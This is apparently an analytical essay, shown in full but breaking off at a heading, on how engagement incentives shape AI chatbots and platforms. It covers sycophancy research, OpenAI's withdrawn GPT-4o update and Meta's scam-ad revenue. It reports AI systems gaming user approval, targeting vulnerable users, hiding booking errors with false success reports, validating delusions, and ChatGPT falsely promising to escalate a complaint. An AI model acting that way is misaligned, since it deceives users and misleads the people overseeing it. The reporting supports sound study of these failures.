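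Longer conversations are also more likely to contain some kinds of worrying messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people with very heavy chatbot use. It found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or they may just be more common when someone is already absorbed in talking to the chatbot.

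People may also keep using a chatbot without being content with it. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who relied on chatbots for emotional support. Several worried about dependence or one-sided validation but carried on, often because they had no affordable alternative; one couldn't pay $200 for therapy. Acme's retention figures would count such a person as a loyal user.

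### What models learn from simulated approval

Acme's chatbot learned to flatter users because its reward signal included their thumbs-up clicks. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why this should be expected. A user approves of an answer within seconds but may take months to find out whether it was good advice. By then, the result is hard to trace to one sentence in one conversation. Training therefore rewards whatever pleases people immediately, and metrics such as retention add to this effect.

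In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated users talk to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and give each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on the results and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal. As a booking assistant, it learned to hide booking errors that the user couldn't see, either by reporting success or by suggesting that the trip was a bad idea.

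In a further test, the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users easy to manipulate and gave the model background notes that let it identify them. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. A company would have trouble noticing this. If 2% of Acme's users were vulnerable, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from those users.

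The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

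These results came from simulated users that the researchers had set up to reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward them. It does show that a model can learn in training to identify such people even if there are very few of them.

A year later, El and Zou ran a similar test without building a weakness into the audience. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. A separate model checked the results for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harms.

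The table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Harm measured | Cases per 1,000, before | Cases per 1,000, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 9 | 13 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 23 | 26 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 57 | 72 |
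| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 51 | 64 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 17 | 48 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 78 | 55 |

These numbers are less alarming than the percentages El and Zou emphasise. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, found in Llama's sales pitches, amounts to three more misleading pitches per thousand. They tested 1,024 products, so a change that small could be chance. They pair it with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from a different version of Llama, trained with the first method, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

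Qwen's social media posts are the strongest case. Disinformation in them nearly tripled, which is very unlikely to be chance, and Qwen was also the model with the biggest gain in appeal. Some of the false claims were minor, such as a death toll of 80 where the article gave at least 78. On the same task, Llama became more accurate as it became more popular. El and Zou found increases in most cases across both training methods and all the harms they measured. This suggests that competing for an audience often makes a model less honest, though how much varies greatly by model and task.

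They also checked the simulated audience against real people in one case. Participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This shows that the training made the descriptions more appealing, but not that the false claims were the reason.

### What happens with real users

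*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Meta on its own customers. The company trained a version of its Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Meta first built a model that predicts which replies will get a heart, then used its predictions as part of the reward signal, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

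In a live A/B test, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone also became bubblier. With too much weight on hearts, a model could start earning them by repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The researchers note that the heart predictor sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

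This is much better evidence than a simulation, since the users and the product were real. The harm was much milder than in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Han and colleagues kept a safety score in the reward throughout and considered the smaller weight a healthy balance.

It is doubtful that more hearts would bring in more money. The researchers found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, with 8% higher odds for a rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies given a heart. But users put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand, so a 28% increase raises the share from 0.10% to 0.13%. If the same relationship held at that scale, the odds of keeping a user would rise by about 0.02%. The real effect could be larger, because a warmer chatbot may also please people who never send hearts, or zero, because people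 who send hearts may just be people who like chatbots.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users rated conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions more favourably than average. Where there were signs that the distortion had happened, ratings were well below average if it concerned value judgements or actions, but still above average if it concerned beliefs about reality. A company that trains on such ratings would get some warning from users who regret what they did, but none from users who have come to believe something false and are happy with it. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

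### Return visits

Acme's manager cares most about whether people come back, and the academic experiments hardly measure that. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return. De Freitas and colleagues observed behaviour, but only for the ten minutes after a goodbye, and their figures on quitting come from people imagining an app they had never used.

The two longer studies paid people to return. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a $100 payment for completing the OpenAI and MIT study. Ibrahim and colleagues paid an hourly rate plus a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 conversations. About 16% of their chatbot users dropped out, at similar rates whether or not the chatbot flattered them.

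That result is weak evidence against the idea that flattery keeps users. With about 340 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a dropout gap of around eight percentage points or more. Acme's 1% gain in daily users was a difference of half a percentage point among the people in its test, far too small for a study of this size to detect.

Companies can detect whether flattery keeps users, and at least some of them check. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots that are already in public use, describes an A/B test for every model update. The main measures of success are how regularly people use the chatbot and how much its users use it. To learn about flattery from such tests, outsiders would need the results of many of them and a measure of how much each version flattered people. Companies seldom release that much. Han and colleagues published a chart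 of predicted and actual Love reactions for ten versions of Meta's chatbot, but with the numbers removed. OpenAI did describe how the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 fared in its A/B test.

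## A company's own account of a failure: ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's post-mortem, published on 2 May, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, published that November, both explain how the update got through the company's checks. OpenAI had reason to present the failure as an honest mistake that it was already correcting. Some of the employees the reporters interviewed spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

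OpenAI's and the reporters' accounts agree that the company gave users' approval more weight in training, that users in the A/B test liked the result, and that some in-house testers didn't. They also agree that OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could settle the disagreement, and that it released the update. OpenAI explains the training in more detail, while the reporters found out more about the testers' objection, the effect on return visits and the version OpenAI restored.

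### How thumbs-up clicks weakened another signal

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, then combined them in one model. April's changes included better use of user feedback, better memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

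The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

That can happen even if nobody changes the main signal. Suppose Acme's main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks score them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66, but at 40% the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes could each shift 20% of the score towards what users like and pass their own tests, yet produce a model that flatters users when engineers combine them. Acme's numbers are invented because OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't give the real weights.

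Individual employees gave other explanations. Georgetown Law quotes Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, who told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, pointed instead to the system message, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

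The feedback signal is still the most likely main cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that reviewed the update afterwards concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But neither account describes retraining the same model without the thumbs-up signal, which would settle the question.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH performed best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The post-mortem says that users liked the update but gives no usage results, although it lists usage patterns among the things that OpenAI's A/B tests measure.

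Acme's manager cares most about the daily return rate, which was higher among real users for HH, a flattering model, than for its predecessor. It is unclear how much of the gain came from flattery, because HH also differed from its predecessor in memory and training data. The four employees did not say how large the gain was.

In the vibe check that came next, the Model Behavior team found that HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users too much. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, that some testers worried more about tone and style, and that some felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off".

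Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. The difference matters because a manager can do little with a complaint that a model feels off, whereas sycophancy is a specific fault that OpenAI had already told its models to avoid in its published rules.

OpenAI's release process had no test that could score the testers' objection. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance and on chatbots that mirror their users, but their work wasn't yet part of that process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI later described its choice as whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

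OpenAI had some reason for its decision at the time, since a few experts can be wrong about what suits millions of people and the A/B test recorded what users actually preferred. But OpenAI had both trained and tested HH partly on users' approval. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test, so the good result was weaker evidence than it looked. The testers applied a different standard, which made their opinion more valuable than a few thousand more thumbs-up clicks.

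Turley oversaw the update, but neither account identifies who gave the final approval. Georgetown Law listed that among the things OpenAI should explain. It also noted that ten days before the update went out, OpenAI had dropped mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before a release.

Neither account shows that managers expected HH to hurt people and released it for the money. Seven lawsuits filed in California that November came closer to that charge, alleging that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). If any reaches trial, the messages in that Slack channel could show how specific the warnings about HH were.

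### Back to another flattering version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users started posting examples of flattery almost immediately. ChatGPT told one user, who was mocking it, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. More alarmingly, it told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some of these users were deliberately trying to catch the model out, so their screenshots give little idea of how often it wrote such answers unprompted.

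By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours. The complaints were much the same as Model Behavior's earlier ones, but they were now public and embarrassing to ignore.

The older version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described GG's answers as "more balanced", which was true compared with HH. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Acme's engineers face the same difficulty, because their training produces the flattery along with the useful abilities.

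GG was still flattering people in the summer, and OpenAI didn't replace it as the default until August. The company took three days to act on flattery that users found ridiculous, but more than three months to replace a version whose flattery many of them didn't mind. That fits the prediction that companies fix the harms users dislike faster than the ones they enjoy. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI could undo HH by restoring an old model but needed a new one to replace GG without losing its abilities.

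Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had his worst experience with ChatGPT in May, after the rollback. For nearly a month, it encouraged him to believe that he had discovered a dangerous weakness in the internet and that the world's fate depended on him. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. OpenAI had software that could detect the problem, though it may not have been using it on Brooks's chats at the time. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI.

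Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have become ill anyway, or which version did the most harm. Some of the warning signs came before the HH version. In March, Altman and other leaders received many strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

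By then, safety researchers had also proposed that ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, which might have helped. They suggested this after the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked heavy use to loneliness. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, when it had heard how badly some users were affected. The doubts about the study were reasonable, because it couldn't show that long use caused loneliness. But a break reminder is easy to remove if it doesn't help, so OpenAI could have tried it on much weaker evidence than a permanent limit would require.

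### The promise to block launches

OpenAI made its first promises in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days before the post-mortem. It admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it would help less for someone like Brooks, who might have reported being very satisfied for most of that month.

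In the post-mortem, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems of personality, deception or reliability, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, Model Behavior's objection could have stopped HH. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

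OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a less validating model that pushed back against delusional thinking. The child safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems and at giving advice suited to the condition. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, though OpenAI replied that it had made "meaningful improvements" there.

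The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the British newspaper The Observer, describes a second comparison. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, tested five chatbots on a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-4o validated the delusions. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 was consistently safe, and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing.

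So OpenAI fixed much of the behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the company kept its promise, which concerned what happens when testers dislike a version that users love. A model that scores well on sycophancy gives no evidence either way, and if OpenAI did hold back a popular version, outsiders might never hear of it. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

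### Users who wanted the old model back

GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o, but after a fierce backlash it brought the model back for paying subscribers and kept it until February 2026, when some users held a funeral for it. OpenAI therefore kept selling the riskier model to people who preferred it for about six months after it had a safer one.

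Complaints led OpenAI to remove a flattering model in April and to restore one in August. A company that relies on public complaint to correct its mistakes will respond to whatever its most vocal users dislike, which may include a safety improvement. But the users who complained in August had a real loss, because some had come to depend on GPT-4o for company, and withdrawing it abruptly could have hurt them too.

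That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees who could read it on Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to the memo that set the goal of increasing daily users by 5%. The same month, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Users could now choose its personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

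This sequence resembles the predicted one, in which a company that adopts a limit alone weakens it when rivals gain ground. Elon Musk's company faced similar pressure. A Washington Post investigation, cited in the Pulitzer Center article, found that Musk had personally pushed to make the company's chatbot, Grok, more provocative to revive its popularity. In Nicholls's test, Grok 4.1 was the most dangerous of the five.

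Later tests count against the idea that Code Orange led OpenAI to undo its safety work, because GPT-5.2 did very well with Nicholls's simulated user. OpenAI may have made the chatbot warmer without making it agree with delusions. The memo is good evidence of what managers were under pressure to achieve. Showing that safety staff were overruled because of it would require an example of a safeguard that they proposed and managers rejected for the sake of the 5% target.

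OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". But a target for daily users includes everyone who returns, whether or not their use is healthy. OpenAI could make the phrase more meaningful by excluding users who show signs of dependence from the total it is trying to raise, so that the product team would gain nothing from keeping them.

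### The plan for erotic conversations

Altman also announced in October 2025 that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI wasn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Some OpenAI staff had made a similar argument five years earlier in the dispute over Replika, saying that adults should be free to do as they liked.

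OpenAI had just appointed a council of eight outside experts on well-being, and planned to ask them how erotica might affect users. The council opposed the feature, a member told The Observer in February 2026, and a second source close to the council confirmed this. OpenAI decided to go ahead anyway. The member found this "frustrating", but accepted that the council had agreed only to advise. Its members dealt mainly with employees who already took the problem seriously, and did not know what the rest of the company thought.

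OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after resistance from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Employees had argued that pornography contradicted the company's mission. Investors worried that it would complicate relations with business customers and attract regulators' attention.

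OpenAI gave two reasons of its own. It said it had higher priorities, though it still believed in "treating adults like adults". According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), it also said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The first reason is plausible, because OpenAI shut down its Sora video app in the same week and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The second is close to what the council's members might have asked for.

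The people who objected on safety grounds got the result they wanted, but probably not because of their objection alone. OpenAI had already heard the council's advice and chosen not to follow it. By March, however, the feature had also begun to look bad for business. Staff and advisers may still have mattered, since investors would have found it harder to stop a feature that had launched on time. Because OpenAI shelved the plan without renouncing it, the same argument could arise again when the commercial position changes.

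### Counting users in distress

After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety systems team estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

The percentages are so small that modest errors could change them greatly. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, it would produce 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. The company hasn't disclosed how it defines or detects these delusions, and according to the Pulitzer Center article, even members of its well-being council don't know how it arrived at the number. OpenAI has warned that the estimates "may significantly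 change as we learn more".

The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have shown signs of psychosis even if they had never used it. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use one. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that range counts people who might be vulnerable, most of whom won't have a crisis in any given week. OpenAI also took the sample too late to measure the damage from HH and GG, because it wasn't searching conversations for psychological distress that spring.

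Still, an A/B test of Acme's size could easily miss a harm this rare, even if Acme measured the right thing. Among 100,000 users, a version that raised the rate of psychosis or mania by a fifth would increase the number of people affected each week from 70 to 84, a difference that could be due to chance. The same increase among 800 million users would affect 112,000 more people a week.

Once a product is in use, the company can look directly for people in trouble. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* quotes an August 2025 OpenAI post describing part of its system. When OpenAI's software detects a user planning to harm someone else, the software passes the conversation to a "small team" that can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, they may refer the case to the police.

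The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that searches through millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, a former reviewer, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

Hiring more reviewers would help, but it would cost OpenAI money without adding daily users. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each conversation can read 480 in a 40-hour week. Reading one conversation from each of the 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate within a week would take nearly 1,200 full-time reviewers. Software therefore has to do most of the sorting, and managers have to decide how many of the flagged conversations people should read, and how soon.

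OpenAI says it relies mainly on the model itself, which it trains to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to real-world help. State investigators may examine more closely how well that works. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states were investigating possible harm to ChatGPT's users and that OpenAI had received a subpoena. The company pointed to its stronger protections for minors and for people in difficulty. Investigators can use a subpoena to obtain records that a company leaves out of a post-mortem, such as those showing who approved HH and what the testers had told them.

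## Leaked documents on Meta's revenue from scam advertising

Leaked documents from Meta give a dollar figure for the harm, which OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update did not, and a limit on how much revenue staff could give up to reduce it. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham described the documents in articles published in November and December 2025. The articles won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them.

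The files date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, the Gulf Times copy of the first article. That range makes them better evidence than one unhappy employee's notes. But the published extracts may not be typical, because somebody chose which files to leak and the reporters chose which passages to quote. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Several of his replies explain where a figure came from, which suggests that the documents are genuine.

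### Two estimates of the revenue

In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. A second estimate covers only "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta's apps showed these ads 15 billion times a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, around 4% of its revenue.

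Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted "many" legitimate ads. He told Reuters that Meta had later found the true share to be lower but declined to give the new figure. His objection did not address the $7 billion figure.

The estimate could also be too low, since one based on Meta's rules would miss scams that don't break them. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, including ads for fake concert tickets and designer goods at 80% off, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". But the police may have picked scams that Meta had failed to catch, so we can't tell from their list how many such ads there were.

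In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach, which concentrated on countries where they expected regulators to act soon. They then settled on reducing scam advertising's share of revenue from a baseline of 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

Those targets are less ambitious in dollars, because Meta is growing quickly. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against Meta over scam ads, gives its 2025 revenue as about $201 billion, up from $164.5 billion in 2024. Banned ads would have earned Meta $16.6 billion in 2024 at 10.1% of revenue and $14.7 billion in 2025 at 7.3%, a drop of 28% in share but only 12% in dollars. If Meta's revenue stays at its level in the second quarter of 2026, even 6% comes to about $14.6 billion a year.

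### Strikes and penalty bids

Besides requiring 95% certainty of fraud before a ban, Meta let some advertisers keep running ads after it had caught them. According to documents seen by Reuters, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it. Some big spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

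It is reasonable to treat large and small advertisers somewhat differently, because a company that runs a thousand times as many ads will attract more mistaken flags. A fair rule would look at strikes per ad. But mistaken flags can hardly explain the case of Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's top 200 advertisers worldwide. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules on deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more. A journalist who visited the company's listed address found it was on a residential street in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing. Meta said it had since cut ties with the company but did not say when.

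The higher price was a penalty bid, which Meta introduced in 2024 for advertisers it suspected but wasn't certain enough to ban. Advertisers compete for space in an auction. In a simple version, the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the next one. Suppose an honest shop bids $10 and a suspected scammer bids $12. The scammer wins and pays $10. With a $3 penalty, the scammer's bid counts as $9, so the shop wins and pays $9. Meta earns $1 less and shows one fewer scam ad. But if the scammer bids $15, the scammer still wins and pays $13, so Meta earns $3 more than without the penalty and the user still sees the scam.

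Many scammers can probably afford a penalty. The leaked estimates imply that Meta earned about $1.30 per thousand showings of a high-risk scam ad. A scammer who takes $1,000 from one viewer in 100,000 makes an average of $10 per thousand showings. A small penalty would therefore drive out the least profitable scams first and leave the ones that take the most money from their victims.

Stone told Reuters that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the months after they began found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, Meta accepted a small loss of revenue to reduce scams, which counts against the idea that it introduced the penalties to make money. This result doesn't show whether Meta chose penalties over bans because bans would have cost more.

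### The revenue guardrail

In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, a revenue guardrail barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that might cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Meta's revenue in those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. That was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from scam ads that presented "higher legal risk".

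The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious. We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone told Reuters that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit. A projection is an estimate of what enforcement will cost, but the manager was telling staff to stay within a limit.

Two other figures in the leak make it less likely that the guardrail was a strict limit. In 2025, Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had been bringing in $67 million a month. Losing that income for two months would have used up almost the whole allowance. To reduce banned ads from 10.1% to 7.3% of revenue, Meta would have to remove ads worth 2.8% of its revenue, nearly 19 times what the guardrail allowed. Staff could have done both under a strict limit only if removing an ad cost Meta much less than the ad had earned, or if most of the work fell outside the guardrail.

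Removing an ad usually costs less than the ad earned, because the next bidder gets the space. If Meta recovered 80% of the revenue this way, it could remove $675 million of scam ads, or 19% of the riskiest group, for a loss of $135 million. At 95%, it could remove $2.7 billion, or 77%. Comparing the $135 million with the riskiest group's $3.5 billion therefore makes the guardrail look tighter than it was, perhaps by a lot. Nobody outside Meta knows the real recovery rate.

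The guardrail also counted revenue from "benign" ads that staff blocked by mistake. Meta has good reason to limit such mistakes, which hurt honest businesses, but a limit meant only to protect those businesses would not count scam ads. Because Meta's limit did, a team that never made a mistake could still have reached it.

The theory predicts this sort of cap for safety measures with a visible cost. Meta's earlier priorities also fit the theory. In 2022, the company classified scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands. According to a document from that year, this was because impersonation risked upsetting advertisers and public figures, and so threatened engagement and revenue.

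### What happened when Meta disbanded its China team

China blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on them abroad. Meta's sales to those companies rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that 19% of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The retailers Shein and Temu, which were not the source of the problem, together spent about $6.2 billion a year. Banned ads therefore made up nearly 29% of the other Chinese advertisers' spending.

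Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies, which recruit smaller ones and earn a commission of about 10%. When Meta's software flagged an ad from one of the agencies' protected accounts, the ad kept running until an employee reviewed it. The review could take days, and sometimes it never happened.

Horwitz tested this by buying ads that asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week. The systems blocked an early attempt made without the agencies, but ads bought through agency accounts reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tools suggested adding the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The test was too small to show how common the problem was, but it confirmed one of the leaked claims without relying on the documents.

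In 2024, Meta created a team to deal with fraud from China. The table shows how the share of banned ads changed, and what each share would be worth in a year with sales of $18.4 billion.

| Period | Enforcement in China | Banned ads' share of sales | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | No dedicated team | 19% | $3.5bn |
| Second half of 2024 | Dedicated team at work | Down to 9% | $1.7bn |
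| Mid-2025 | Team disbanded | About 16% | $2.9bn |

The team was "asked to pause" its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document from late 2024. Meta then disbanded it and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies to "unlock" revenue.

The crackdown removed ads worth about $1.8 billion a year, and ads worth about $1.3 billion came back. If other advertisers bought all the empty space at similar prices, Meta lost almost nothing. If nobody bought it, and honest Chinese sales stayed the same, Meta lost about $2 billion a year, which would be 1.2% of its total revenue, or eight times the guardrail it set for the vetting team a few months later.

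As a natural experiment, this is stronger than most comparisons of before and after, because the share fell while the team worked and rose once it stopped. But other things changed too:

- **New agencies.** Meta let new Chinese agencies in at about the same time. Their ads were worth $240 million a year, and half broke the rules. That adds less than one percentage point to the share of banned ads, which rose by seven. Meta restored the freeze in late 2024, though the agencies it had already admitted could have kept growing.
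- **Fewer honest ads.** The share would also rise if honest companies spent less. Even if Shein and Temu had stopped advertising altogether, however, it would have risen only from 9% to about 14%.
- **Timing and measurement.** Scams on Meta's platforms decline worldwide during China's Golden Week holiday in October. A figure taken that month would make the team look more effective than it was. Meta may also have changed how it counted banned ads.
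- **Adaptation.** Scammers might have found ways around the team's methods even if it had stayed.

Researchers would need monthly figures for China and for other countries to separate these explanations. Still, it would take several of these explanations together to account for the whole rise, so the end of the crackdown probably caused much of it.

Meta's reasons for ending the crackdown are less clear. Stone told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg didn't order its closure. He said Zuckerberg had told staff "to redouble efforts to reduce them all across the globe, including in China". The reporters couldn't find out what Zuckerberg had said. Meta may well have planned a temporary team, but that doesn't explain why it also shelved measures that worked.

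In February 2025, managers stopped trying to bring Chinese ads into line with the rest of the world and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this was part of an effort to focus on the highest-risk harms worldwide. That could make sense if staff could prevent more fraud elsewhere, but Meta believed that roughly a quarter of all its scam and banned ads came from China.

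The clearest evidence about motives comes from May 2025, when staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled many of the accounts. Another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, and wanted to check first that colleagues working on ad growth didn't object. Staff already knew the ads broke the rules, so doubt about whether they were fraudulent can't explain the answer. Stone said the numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. The exchange shows how two employees understood the decision, but not who made it.

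### Evidence that scam ads declined

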